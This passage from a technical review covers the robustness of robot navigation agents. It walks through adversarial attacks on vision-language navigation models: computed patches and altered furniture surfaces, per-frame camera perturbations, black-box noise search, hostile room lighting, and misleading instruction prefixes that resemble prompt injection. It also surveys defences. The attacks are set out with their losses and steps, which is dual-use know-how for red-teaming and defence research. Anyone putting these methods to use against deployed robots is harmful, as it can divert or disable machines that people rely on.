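Huang and colleagues changed the rule without improving the depth estimates. Each cell has an evidence score between −E and E, and a positive score means an obstacle. An obstacle reading adds E/2 and always makes the score positive, while a free-space reading subtracts E/2. Two free-space readings in a row can therefore clear even a cell with the maximum score. This change raised VLFM's success rate to 50.7%. Also letting the robot move to another viewpoint within known space when no frontier remained raised it to 61.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from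 how the agent handled depth errors. On a physical robot, a system with VLFM's original mapping and frontier rules failed all six runs, and one with both changes succeeded in all six.

The new rule has a weakness with glass doors because it relies on readings of free space, which a sensor produces when it measures through the glass. The system blocks cells where a forward movement fails, and visual evidence cannot unblock them, but the robot has to bump into the door first.

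Predicted depth has smoother errors than NavTrust's random noise, so the closing map is a likely but unproven explanation for VLFM's score of zero. Random noise could have a similar effect in a simpler way. A 640 by 480 depth image contains about 307,000 readings, so if one in a thousand wrongly marks open floor as an obstacle, each frame adds about 300 false obstacle points.

NavTrust's other agents show that using depth does not always lead to collapse. The table gives success rates in percent, and ETPNav's are from RxR.

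| Agent | Clean depth | Gaussian noise | Multipath interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | 47 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 34 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | 27 |

WMNav makes its main decisions from a colour panorama and uses depth mostly to place things on a map, which Jiang and colleagues suggest keeps bad depth out of its reasoning. ETPNav is harder to explain, because it predicts waypoints from depth alone yet lost only three percentage points under Gaussian noise. Its paths became less efficient, with an SPL retention of 0.79 compared with WMNav's 0.86. Missing depth data did more damage, lowering its success to 37%. An agent's tolerance of bad depth data apparently depends on the kind of error, how much the agent uses the sensor, and how it turns depth into possible routes.

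### When the wording changes

NavTrust changes instructions by altering capital letters, masking words, rewriting the instruction in another style, adding a misleading prefix, or inserting misleading text into the system prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate on RxR for the first three.

| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | +2 | +1 | −1 |
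| Half the words masked | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

Rewriting instructions in formal language did more harm than hiding half the words. A person could probably still follow "proceed to the culinary area", but an agent that learned from "walk to the kitchen" may not connect the two. Jiang and colleagues point to vocabulary as an explanation. ETPNav's small language encoder was trained on a narrow range of instructions, and it splits rare words into fragments that the planner never learned to connect with a scene. NaVid and Uni-NaVid build on language models with much broader training, but their success rates also fell considerably.

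Misleading prefixes lowered success by roughly 10 to 30 points across the three agents. The prefixes imitate deliberate prompt injection, but a household robot can also receive irrelevant text by accident, for instance when its microphone picks up a television. Jiang and colleagues could not apply the system-prompt version to ETPNav because of how its text processing is built in.

Some changes of style improve performance. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) tested OmniNav and Uni-NaVid with several rewordings. Concise and first-person versions raised both agents' success rates above those with the original instructions, while verbose versions gave similar or worse results. Some original instructions may be longer than the agent needs. However, Uni-NaVid had many fewer successes with NavTrust's rewrites, so the effect depends on the wording.

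Changing the language of an instruction can lower an agent's success rate more than changing the style. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions, 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, whose training included all these languages, stayed between 54% and 60%. ETPNav was therefore the better choice for a Hindi speaker, although formal English hurt its performance more than Uni-NaVid's.

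### One route in a laboratory

Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a robotics laboratory and counted the steps each needed to reach the goal. Under clean conditions, both took 25. With low light and noise, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav took 50 steps. With blackouts, Uni-NaVid failed again and ETPNav took 52. ETPNav failed when the instructions had masked words and when they were rewritten formally, but Uni-NaVid reached the goal in 41 and 55 steps, respectively.

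These results match the simulations, in which depth helped with poor colour images and broader language training helped with unfamiliar wording. However, these results cannot show how often either agent would fail, since an agent that succeeds in half its attempts has an even chance of failing any one of them. Step counts from one route also don't show whether the order would be the same in another room. Small differences in step count mean little. After retraining, ETPNav's count in noisy low light fell by 8 steps, from 50 to 42, but one full look round takes 24 steps with 15-degree turns, as in R2R-CE.

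### Training an agent for bad images

NavTrust compares several ways to make ETPNav more robust. Data augmentation trains the agent on corrupted images. The corruption can change with every frame or stay the same for a whole episode, and training can also give more weight to the corruptions on which the agent does worst. Distillation trains a teacher model on corrupted data, then trains a student to reproduce the teacher's decisions and internal features from corrupted input. Adapters are small added layers, about 4% of the model's parameters, that learn to correct an image encoder's output while the original network stays fixed.

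The scores below are retention scores on R2R. Without mitigation, ETPNav's depth score was 0.62.

| Method | Colour | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Augmentation, weighted towards weak results | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Augmentation per episode, stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
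| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Adapters gave the best result for depth and by far the worst for colour. With colour adapters, the agent succeeded in only 14–30% of episodes, depending on the corruption, although the original ETPNav had ranked among the more robust agents on colour images. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the colour encoder, which preserves less of the scene's geometry than the depth encoder. A builder might therefore combine adapters for depth with augmentation for colour, but the comparison did not test this. Of the methods tested, distillation is the best single choice for a robot that needs both sensors.

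Keeping the same corruption throughout an episode worked better than changing it every frame. It is also more realistic for many lasting faults, such as a dirty lens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that frame-by-frame changes make ETPNav's graph of places unstable.

The results behind the averages again differ widely. Per-episode augmentation gave 59% success under Gaussian depth noise, compared with 33% for frame-by-frame augmentation, but only 25% with missing data, compared with 51%. The published scores also match the results of dividing every success rate by 65%, the original agent's success rate on clean inputs. This calculation would count any general improvement from retraining as robustness.

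Training an agent on some faults may not prepare it for others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to train on the corruptions used in their test. When the team augmented training with cropped, shifted and recoloured images, success with a narrower camera view rose from 42.5% to 71.7%, but success with lens spatter fell from 33.6% to 23.9%. NavTrust's augmentation uses the benchmark's own corruptions, so the resulting scores are best read as results for faults that a developer has anticipated.

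### Repairing images and maps

Another approach cleans the navigation model's input without changing the model. Zhang and Chen's FlowDec restores each image before NaVid receives it. It learns from artificially altered images, without using the test corruptions, and checks that the change between two restored frames fits the robot's last movement. Averaged over the six most harmful corruptions, it raised NaVid's success rate on R2R-CE from about 22% to 27%, a relative gain of 25%. This recovers roughly a quarter of the success lost to the corruptions. FlowDec adds about 0.17 seconds to each decision, which already takes 0.37 seconds.

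FlowDec raised a four-legged robot's successes from 14 to 25 out of 80 trials, with 20 trials in each of four tasks. Even with this repair, the robot failed most of the time. These trials are better evidence than a test on a single route, although the two indoor tasks used artificial noise.

Knowing which depth readings to distrust often helps. Tsai trained a small network to rate the reliability of each pixel's depth reading and discarded those with low ratings. The robot does not treat a discarded reading as an obstacle or as free space, and it slows from 0.5 to 0.15 m/s when more than 40% of the image is unreliable. Under severe glare, the robot reached the goal in 96 of 105 runs, with one collision. With a stricter filter based on the camera's own confidence values, it reached the goal in only 49 of 89 runs because the filter left too much of the floor unknown. With a network that filled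 in missing depth, it reached the goal in 66 of 81 runs, but 6.5% of real obstacle cells were marked as free, compared with 1.8% for Tsai's method.

Filling in depth is more useful for glass, where the sensor may never get a correct reading. Zheng and colleagues use a model to predict the relative depth of the scene, then use the sensor to set the scale. They fit the scale on many small patches of the image and keep the fit that best matches the sensor across the whole image, so that readings from ordinary walls outweigh those from glass. On their 316 hardest images, the average depth error was 17%, compared with 32% when they fitted all pixels at once. The method fails when glass fills most of the view and the sensor returns plausible distances to whatever is behind the glass.

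An extra sensor can help a robot detect glass. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) adds ultrasound to a time-of-flight camera on a drone weighing less than 300 g. Sound bounces off a pane that light passes through, so the two sensors are less likely to both miss a glass door.

### Rewriting the instruction

To handle unfamiliar wording, Jiang and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite each instruction in the plain style of the training data before the agent received it. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 trained for this task raised the retention score by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, which was only prompted, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. The trained model was better at removing misleading text, while o3 was better at paraphrasing unusual styles. ETPNav, which has the weakest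 language encoder, gained the most, as one would expect.

In the laboratory, rewriting the formal instruction cut Uni-NaVid's route from 55 steps to 33. ETPNav had failed with the original wording but reached the goal in 49 steps after the rewrite. Rewriting works best when the original instruction still contains the whole route. If "left" or "right" is missing, the rewriting model can only guess, and the agent will receive that guess as a clear instruction.

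## Patches, altered objects and altered camera images

An attacker can calculate a pattern that does a navigation agent as much harm as possible, whereas a dirty lens harms it by chance. The attacker can print the pattern on a sticker, cover a piece of furniture with it or add it to the camera images before the model receives them. These attacks leave the navigation model unaltered, unlike a backdoor attack that uses an ordinary object as its trigger. An attacker can also use room lighting in much the same way.

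### Why one good view is not enough

A pattern that fools a navigation agent's model in one frame can fail a few steps later, because the agent may record the same object dozens of times on one trip, whereas an image classifier processes a single photograph. For example, a camera that spreads a 79-degree view over 640 pixels records a 30 cm wide patch as about 39 pixels wide from 3 m away and about 116 from 1 m. At 3 m each pixel covers nearly 8 mm of the patch, so 5 mm squares that are distinct at 1 m blend together. If the robot looks at the patch from 60 degrees to one side, the patch's width in the image roughly halves.

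The usual remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to compute the pattern from many views at once. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Write R(P, v) for the image of the scene from view v with pattern P in place, f for the model and y for the correct answer. The attacker then looks for the P that maximises

(1/N) × Σ L(f(R(P, vᵢ)), y)

over N views. A program renders the scene from each view, works out how a small change to each point of the pattern would alter the loss, averages the results and adjusts the pattern. It repeats this many times. The renderer has to be differentiable, meaning that it can trace each image pixel back to the points on the object's surface that affect it.

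Suppose darkening one dot raises the loss by 3 from the front but lowers it by 5 from the side. An attack computed from the front view alone would darken the dot. The average change over both views is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the program lightens it. The finished pattern may be weaker from the front than one made only for that view, but it works from more places.

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) altered the surface of furniture to divert an agent to a place they chose. The agent ended up there in 4.1% of test episodes when they computed the surface from one viewpoint, 12.3% with two viewpoints and 19.1% with three.

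### From furniture to the camera feed and back

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presented an early attack on moving agents. The agents travel through a simulated house to answer a question, such as which room a chessboard is in. The attack finds the three earlier views that contribute most to the agent's answer and changes the surface textures of the objects in them. It changes several objects because an agent recognises a living room partly from the sofa and the laptop, so altering only the chessboard would leave most of the evidence intact. The attack averages its loss over five camera positions, each 1 m from the object and spread over a half-circle.

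The attack cut the share of correct answers from 39.9% to 3.4% when the agent started 50 steps from its target. Liu and colleagues also computed textures that made the agent stop early. When it started 50 steps away, the agent finished 5.58 m from the target instead of 3.82 m, only 0.10 m closer than where it began. When it started 10 steps away, the final distance hardly changed because the agent had little distance to cover.

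This attacker needs the model's parameters, a 3D model of the room and the ability to change the surfaces of several objects. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying and colleagues add a fixed pixel pattern to every frame, which requires control of the camera feed instead. The pattern doesn't shrink or tilt as the robot moves, but it has to work on every image in a trip, and each wrong movement changes which images come next. Earlier methods for image classifiers don't account for this because they treat images as unrelated.

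Ying and colleagues worked out how to take the sequence into account. With d for the fixed pattern and J for the total reward the agent can expect when d is on every frame, the effect of a small change in d is

∇J = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s + d)]

Here π(a | s + d) is the probability that the agent chooses action a given image s with d added, Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect afterwards, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The average E covers the situations the agent meets while under attack. To reduce J, the attacker makes actions with a high Q less likely, so a turn that leads through the right doorway influences the pattern more than a turn that doesn't affect the reward.

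The only information a simpler version needs is whether each sample trip reached its goal. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of agents that navigate to given coordinates.

| Sensor and test set | No attack | Pattern made for unrelated images | Weighted by reward | Weighted by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat-test | 52 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Colour, Gibson | 83 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
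| Colour, MP3D | 51 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth, Habitat-test | 93 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 92 | 44 | 9 | 5 |
| Depth, MP3D | 80 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The new weighting made a large difference in only one row, for depth images on Gibson. In most of the others, the older method had already brought success close to zero. All these patterns came from five sample trips. With 15 trips, the reward-weighted pattern lowered success on Habitat-test depth images to 16%, while success stayed at 49% with the older method. The table can't be used to judge which sensor is safer, because Ying and colleagues allowed different amounts of change to colour and depth images.

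They suggest that a patch stuck on the sensor could produce the same effect, but they didn't test one. A sticker on a lens would be badly out of focus, as dirt is, so it could not reproduce a pattern that depends on individual pixels. For now, the attacker needs access to the robot's software and the model's parameters.

Yang and colleagues also altered furniture, but had the more ambitious aim of choosing the agent's route. They attacked HAMT, a vision-and-language agent that moves between fixed viewpoints. They picked a viewpoint near a large object, such as a sofa or cabinet, and a different route leading away from that viewpoint. They then adjusted the object's surface until the model gave a higher probability to each step of that route. The attacker needs the model's parameters and a 3D model of the building, but doesn't need to know the user's instruction in advance. The researchers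 computed each surface from a set of example instructions and tested it on a new one.

A surface designed to make the agent stop on the spot worked in 76.0% of test episodes on the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset. Without the attack, the agent stopped there in 1.0% of episodes. On RxR, which has longer routes, the agent stopped in 25.2% of episodes with the attack and 14.2% without it. Yang and colleagues think an agent trained on long routes is less likely to stop after four to six steps.

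Diverting the agent to the attacker's destination was harder. The agent finished there in 21.6% of R2R episodes, up from 3.7% in the unaltered building, and in 20.5% of RxR episodes, up from 5.5%. On RxR it passed through the destination in 78.7% of episodes but usually kept going.

The same surfaces lowered success at the user's original task from 82.4% to 53.9% on R2R. Based on these figures, at least about a quarter of the attacked episodes ended somewhere that neither the user nor the attacker had chosen, so the attacker could disrupt a trip more reliably than control its destination.

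These rates apply to trips that pass the altered object, because the researchers moved the agent along the correct route until it got there. HAMT had also trained in the same buildings. Larger objects made stronger attacks. An altered object could mislead the agent even when the instruction didn't mention it, and mentioning it made no significant difference.

### How Chen and colleagues compute a patch

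*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) presents a partly transparent patch that an attacker attaches to the object the agent is looking for. This avoids resurfacing a whole object such as a sofa, which is conspicuous and expensive. The patch targets a modular object-goal agent that recognises objects with the Mask R-CNN detector. The attacker cannot touch the agent but has the detector's parameters and a 3D model of the home.

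The attack begins by choosing viewpoints. A program spaces virtual cameras evenly along circles of several sizes around the object, all at the same height and facing it. It then runs the detector on each view without the patch and discards the views in which the detector does not confidently detect the object, because the attacker learns nothing from a view in which the detector misses the object anyway.

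A differentiable renderer, Mitsuba 3, then produces an image from each remaining viewpoint with the patch attached. The detector, Mask R-CNN, proposes regions of each image that may contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts its outline. The program calculates a loss, which measures how wrong this output is. Errors in the label have a weight of 0.7 in the loss. Errors in the final outline, in deciding whether a region contains anything, and in placing the proposed regions each have a weight of 0.1.

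The patch starts as random noise, 512 by 512 pixels. In each of 100 rounds, the program moves every colour value one step in the direction that raises the average loss. After the texture is finished, the program adjusts the opacity at each point of the patch by the same method. Chen and colleagues separated the two stages because adjusting texture and opacity together can cause conflicting changes and make the patch conspicuous.

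They measured how often the detector missed a television at different stages.

| Patch on the television | Views missed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.01 |
| Random texture | 29.75 |
| Texture computed from one view | 74.38 |
| Texture computed from 20 views | 89.26 |
| The same, with opacity adjusted | 98.35 |

Averaging over views accounts for the increase from 74% to 89%. Adjusting the opacity also strengthens the attack, although its stated purpose is to make the patch harder for people to notice. This is because the published loss includes only the detector's errors, not the patch's visibility. Making the patch nearly invisible, with a uniform opacity of 20%, weakened the attack, and the detector missed only 22.3% of views.

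Chen and colleagues say they tested the patch on 100 views that they had not used to compute it. The percentages fit 121 views instead, since 98.35% is 119 of 121. They generated 120 views in all, so the count probably includes the 20 used to compute the patch. This makes little difference to the result, because even if the two detections both came from the hundred or so new views, the detector missed about 98% of those.

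### What the patch did to navigation

In Chen and colleagues' tests in the Habitat simulator, the agent's average success rate across six kinds of object fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. For comparison, the table also gives success with Liu and colleagues' altered textures. It includes the smallest number of episodes consistent with each row's success rates. Success and SPL are in percent.

| Object | Success, no attack | Success, altered texture | Success, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch | Fewest episodes that fit |
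|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.00 | 100.00 | 60.00 | 63.03 | 14.81 | 5 |
| Plant | 93.75 | 37.50 | 62.50 | 26.60 | 7.98 | 16 |
| Bed | 94.11 | 94.11 | 94.11 | 55.83 | 46.44 | 17 |
| Chair | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.33 | 65.18 | 47.12 | 6 |
| Sofa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.57 | 57.28 | 42.19 | 14 |
| Toilet | 81.25 | 75.00 | 56.25 | 43.32 | 27.42 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues state that they ran 100 episodes for each object. Every success rate would then be a whole-number percentage, but only the television's rates are. The plant's 93.75% and 62.50%, for example, equal 15 and 10 successes out of 16. The true totals could be multiples of the numbers in the last column, such as 96 for the plant. If they are the numbers in that column, the comparison covers only 74 episodes in total, the agent succeeded 15 fewer times with the patch, and the chair's fall of 17 percentage points reflects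 a difference of one episode.

Each object also appeared in only one home, so the average shows that a patch can stop a robot but is weak evidence of how often one would do so elsewhere. A patch is not always the stronger attack either, since changing the plant's whole surface did more damage.

The success rate for the bed did not change, but SPL fell. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path score of a successful trip, which dropped from 0.59 to 0.49, so the agent took longer routes to the bed. A bed is large, so a patch probably leaves much of it exposed. The home may also have had a second bed without a patch, and an object-goal agent can succeed at either. Chen and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

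### Why missed views did not stop every trip

The detector missed the television in 98.35% of test views, but the agent still reached it in 60% of episodes. This is possible because the agent doesn't need to recognise the television in every frame. A modular agent records a detection on its map and can head for that spot even if the detector misses the object in every later frame.

Suppose the television is in view for 40 frames of a trip and each frame is an independent chance to detect it. With a miss rate of 98.35% per frame, the probability of missing it in all 40 is 0.9835 to the power 40, or about 0.51, so the agent detects it at least once on about half of its trips. The altered texture caused the detector to miss 85.12% of views. At that rate, the probability of missing it in all 40 frames is only about 0.002, so at least one detection is almost certain. The agent did reach the television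 in every episode with that texture.

The path lengths fit this account. On successful trips to the television, the average path score fell from 0.63 to about 0.25, as expected if the agent wandered until the detector happened to recognise its target.

The calculation assumes that views are independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the television in one will probably miss it in the next. Forty frames may give the detector only a few independent chances, which makes a complete miss more likely than the calculation suggests. The robot's views also differ from the test views, which were all taken from points on circles centred on the object.

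Chen and colleagues computed the patch in one renderer, Mitsuba 3, and ran the navigation in another, Habitat, which cannot display transparent materials. The patch looked different in Habitat, and its miss rate there may have been lower than 98.35%. The 60% may also come from as few as five episodes, so the calculation can explain how a high miss rate and a moderate failure rate occur together, but it can't predict either rate.

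An attack that makes an agent stop needs to succeed only once, because a false stop ends the trip, whereas an attack that hides a television must succeed in every useful frame. If a surface has a 10% chance of stopping the agent at each of 20 independent views, it will stop the agent on 88% of trips (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). An attack with a modest effect on single images can therefore harm navigation more than one with a near-perfect effect, depending on which mistake each causes.

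### Altering images without the model's parameters

All the attacks described so far use gradients calculated from the model's parameters. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, July 2026) instead searches for a harmful pattern by trial and error. The pattern is Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that resembles haze or dust on the lens, and the attacker adds it to every camera image.

In each round the attacker tries ten variations of the current pattern, and the agent repeats the whole trip with each. If the agent leaves the correct route, the score depends on how far from the goal it stops and how much its SPL falls. If it stays on the route, the score is

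R = Σ (p_wrong − p_right)

where, at each step, p_right is the probability the model gives to the correct action and p_wrong is its probability for the likeliest incorrect one. Say the model gives the correct turn 90% and a wrong one 5%, and under another pattern 50% and 45%. The agent turns correctly both times, but the step's score rises from −0.85 to −0.05, which tells the attacker that the second pattern has brought the agent close to a mistake. The search keeps the best variation, combines features of the top two to produce new ones, and continues for up to 20 rounds.

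Li and Jiang tested HAMT on 2,349 instructions and MapGPT, an agent that plans with a general-purpose language model, on 165. The attack success rates below are percentages of the trips that the agent completed with clean images.

| Change to the images | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67 | 48.60 | 55.26 |
| Black patch | 38.74 | 17.78 | 27.40 |
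| Gaussian noise | 19.10 | 58.76 | 76.92 |
| AdvNav | 49.70 | 65.96 | 87.30 |

Hiding part of the image reduced HAMT's performance more, while changing the whole image reduced MapGPT's more. A developer who tested only one kind of disturbance could easily misjudge which agent was more robust.

The MapGPT figures may partly reflect chance. AdvNav's 87.30% with GPT-4V fits 55 failures among 63 originally successful trips, while the brightness result fits 42 among 76. No single number of successful trips fits all four results in that column, although the instructions were the same. This suggests that MapGPT doesn't always make the same choices when it repeats a trip. If so, a search with many attempts can select a harmless pattern because the agent happened to fail on that attempt. An agent that fails one trip in 20 by chance will fail at least once in ten harmless attempts about 40% of the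 time. Repeating both the clean trip and the attacked trip several times would show whether the pattern or chance caused the failure. HAMT always takes its most probable action, so its 49.70% is more reliable.

The "black-box" attack also assumes considerable access. The attacker alters every frame, replays the same instruction in the same building, reads the model's action probabilities and learns the final score, which depends on knowing the correct goal. In a smaller test on HAMT, the attack succeeded in 47.9% of cases when it used both the action probabilities and the final score. Without the action probabilities, it succeeded in 30.9%, compared with 23.4% for random search. An outsider who can only watch the robot move would lose much of the attack's advantage over random search.

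Anyone who can rewrite a robot's camera feed in this way may also be able to send false commands to its motors, so the method is more convincing as a stress test for developers, which is partly how Li and Jiang present it. On HAMT, it took an average of 6.8 rounds per instruction, at about 32 seconds per round, so a developer can search for weak points in an instruction in under four minutes on average.

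### What each attacker has to control

The five attacks on navigation agents all took place in simulators, and their requirements differ more than their results do.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Surfaces of several objects | Model parameters, 3D model of the room |
| Ying and colleagues | Every camera frame | Model parameters, sample trips |
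| Yang and colleagues | Surface of one large object | Model parameters, 3D model of the building, example routes |
| Chen and colleagues | A patch on the target object | Detector parameters, 3D model of the home |
| Li and Jiang | Every camera frame | Action probabilities, final scores, repeated trips |

A visitor could plausibly stick a patch on a television, but obtaining the agent's model and a 3D scan of the house beforehand is harder. The attacker would not need that model if a pattern computed on another model also worked on it. Liu and colleagues computed textures on one agent and tried them on three others. On the longest trips, those three agents finished 5.4 to 5.7 m from the target, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 m in clean scenes.

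Recent research on robot arms supports the same conclusion. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the visual features that two vision-language-action models computed from the same images. A single linear formula predicted about 65% of the variation in one model's features from the other's. A patch that shifts the features of the attacker's own model should therefore tend to shift those of a model the attacker hasn't seen. The researchers report that their patch transferred between models and worked in physical trials. But an arm's main camera usually stays in one place, so these trials don't show that a patch would keep working as a robot approaches it from across a room.

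### Finding a patch and removing it

One defence looks for a suspicious region in the image and fills it in before the image reaches the navigation model. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, both to locate a patch and to restore what it covers. The researchers developed it for tasks such as image classification and face recognition, not navigation.

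In a house, a defence that removes suspicious regions and restores the image has to distinguish adversarial patches from posters, patterned cushions and children's drawings. If it removes too much, it may erase the landmark mentioned in the instruction. It also suits only small patches. If an attacker has resurfaced a whole sofa, removing the suspicious region also removes the sofa, and if haze covers the entire frame, there is no clean area from which to restore the image.

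### Certified methods

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) does this for image classification by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it produces the same image as it would without the patch, so the classifier still gives the correct label under that mask. Therefore, if the labels under all the masks agree, they are all correct.

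If some answers disagree, the defence takes the masked image behind each dissenting answer and adds a second mask, trying each position in turn. A wrong answer changes when the second mask hides the patch, while a correct answer from a first mask that already hides the patch stays the same. A cleverer pattern doesn't help the attacker, because this test doesn't depend on what the patch looks like.

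The guarantee weakens as the robot approaches the patch. The 30 cm patch is 39 pixels wide from 3 m and 116 pixels wide from 1 m, so a mask sized to cover it at 3 m is too small at 1 m. Larger masks hide more of the scene and make correct answers less likely. The method is also slow, because a defence with 36 masks has to run the model at least 36 times for each image. The proof covers only the label of one image, so it doesn't guarantee that a robot that gets most labels right will reach its destination.

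### Moving to get a better view

Unlike a fixed classifier, a robot can look again from another position. In *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), Wu and colleagues train two networks together. One combines the views so far into an estimate of what the object is, and the other chooses the camera's next movement to improve that estimate. They train with patches that are not tailored to any particular attack, so that the defence doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's method. They tested the defence on face recognition and object detection with a moving camera, but not on navigation to a goal.

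The television results suggest that extra views would help a navigating robot much more against some attacks than others. Ten further independent views would give an 80% chance of at least one detection against the altered texture, which hid the television in 85% of views, but only about 15% against the patch that hid it in 98.35%. Attackers average over viewpoints to defeat this defence, so the extra views must be ones they didn't anticipate, such as from much higher up or from the far side of the object. Each detour also uses time and battery, and a narrow hallway may leave the robot no room to move to another viewpoint.

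### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, is the only defence here that its developers measured on navigation. Liu and colleagues retrained a question-answering agent with their altered textures and tested it on 110 questions in five simulated houses. They computed new textures against the retrained agent, which makes the test fair, since a real attacker would also adapt.

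| Training | Correct answers under attack | Final distance to target under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67% | 1.39 m |
| With random noise | 8.49% | 1.32 m |
| With altered textures | 23.56% | 1.17 m |

The retrained agent stopped 22 cm closer to its target on average, but it still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. The test is small, and the agent dates from 2018, well before current vision-language-action models.

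For those models the closest evidence again comes from robot arms. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained the image encoder of the OpenVLA model. They trained it to produce the original encoder's features for a clean image, whether it was given that image or a patched version. The rest of the model needed no further training.

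The original model failed every task when attacked with the paper's own patch, which covered 5% of the image. The retrained version failed 66% of them on average, while its failure rate on clean images rose by less than two percentage points. Retraining helped least on the longest tasks, where the model still failed 91% of the time. It reduced failures by 36 percentage points against one older type of patch but by only 19 against another.

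Xu and colleagues also attacked two models that use a second camera on the robot arm's wrist, and these failed less often than OpenVLA. The extra view may have helped, although the models differ in other ways too. A depth sensor could help a navigation robot in a similar way. A flat patch on a sofa changes the sofa's colours but not its shape, so a robot that no longer recognises the sofa can still detect a solid object and steer around it. However, this does not help a robot that needs to find a sofa.

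## Hostile light and false sensor signals

A depth sensor or laser scanner can protect a robot from a flat patch only if its readings are accurate, and an attacker can falsify them. An attacker can also change the room lighting, which alters the brightness of nearly every pixel and may lead the model to choose a different movement. Light shone at a camera adds shapes to the image that aren't in the room, or gives a stereo camera a wrong distance, so the robot may stop for an obstacle that doesn't exist. False readings in a laser scanner or satellite receiver make the position estimate wrong, so the planner works out a route from the wrong starting point.

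### Controlling the lights in a house

Dim light makes navigation less reliable even when nobody intends harm. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can make an agent fail by controlling only the lights.

A pilot study tested SPOC, an agent that learned by imitating shortest paths through simulated homes. SPOC searched for named objects in 200 episodes while the researchers varied the light's intensity from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Its success rate didn't rise or fall steadily with brightness, and the best and worst settings differed by nearly ten percentage points. Even at an intensity of 0, the success rate was within ten points of the best, so the simulated images were presumably not black. The paper doesn't relate the simulator's intensity settings to the brightness of a real lamp.

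That gap is weak evidence on its own. SPOC succeeds in about half of these episodes, so with 200 fresh episodes at each of the 21 settings, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst results by about 13 points. The researchers probably reused the same episodes, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it unless the agent always makes the same choices in the same situation.

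The full attack begins with a static search, in which the light stays constant throughout each trip. The attacker runs the whole trip in slightly brighter light and again in slightly darker light, scores both, and moves towards the more harmful setting. An occasional step the other way keeps the search from getting stuck. The search ends when a trip fails or the attempts run out. The score is

J = Σ (t/T) × dₜ

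where dₜ is the straight-line distance from the agent to the goal at step t, and T is the number of steps in the trip. The weight t/T rises to 1 because an agent can often correct an early detour but not a late one. Suppose the distances on one four-step trip are 5, 6, 3 and 1 m, and on another 5, 3, 1 and 6 m. Both add up to 15 m, but the first trip scores 7.5 and the second, which ends far from the goal, scores 9.5. The weights helped only a little in practice. In tests on FLaRe, a version of SPOC that learned further by trial and error, they spoiled 3 to 4 percentage points more trips than equal weights did.

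Next, the attacker switches the light between off and the brightness that the static search found. At each step, the attacker works out what the agent would do next with the light on and with it off, and switches if that would increase the angle between the agent's new heading and the direction of the goal. For example, if the goal is straight ahead and the agent would drive forward with the light on but turn 30 degrees with it off, the attacker turns the light off. The rule doesn't account for walls, so it can help the agent when the way to the goal leads through a doorway to one side.

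Li, Tang and colleagues tested both agents on finding an object, fetching an object and visiting every room. They report 576 episodes in total, but their three test sets of 200, 200 and 172 add up to 572. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded in normal light but failed under attack. Random switching makes as many switches as the timed attack, but at random steps.

| Agent and task | One random brightness | Static search | Random switching | Timed switching |
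|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23 | 60 | 86 | 96 |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPOC, visit every room | 24 | 52 | 70 | 71 |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12 | 47 | 48 | 53 |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17 | 69 | 74 | 94 |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15 | 57 | 70 | 75 |

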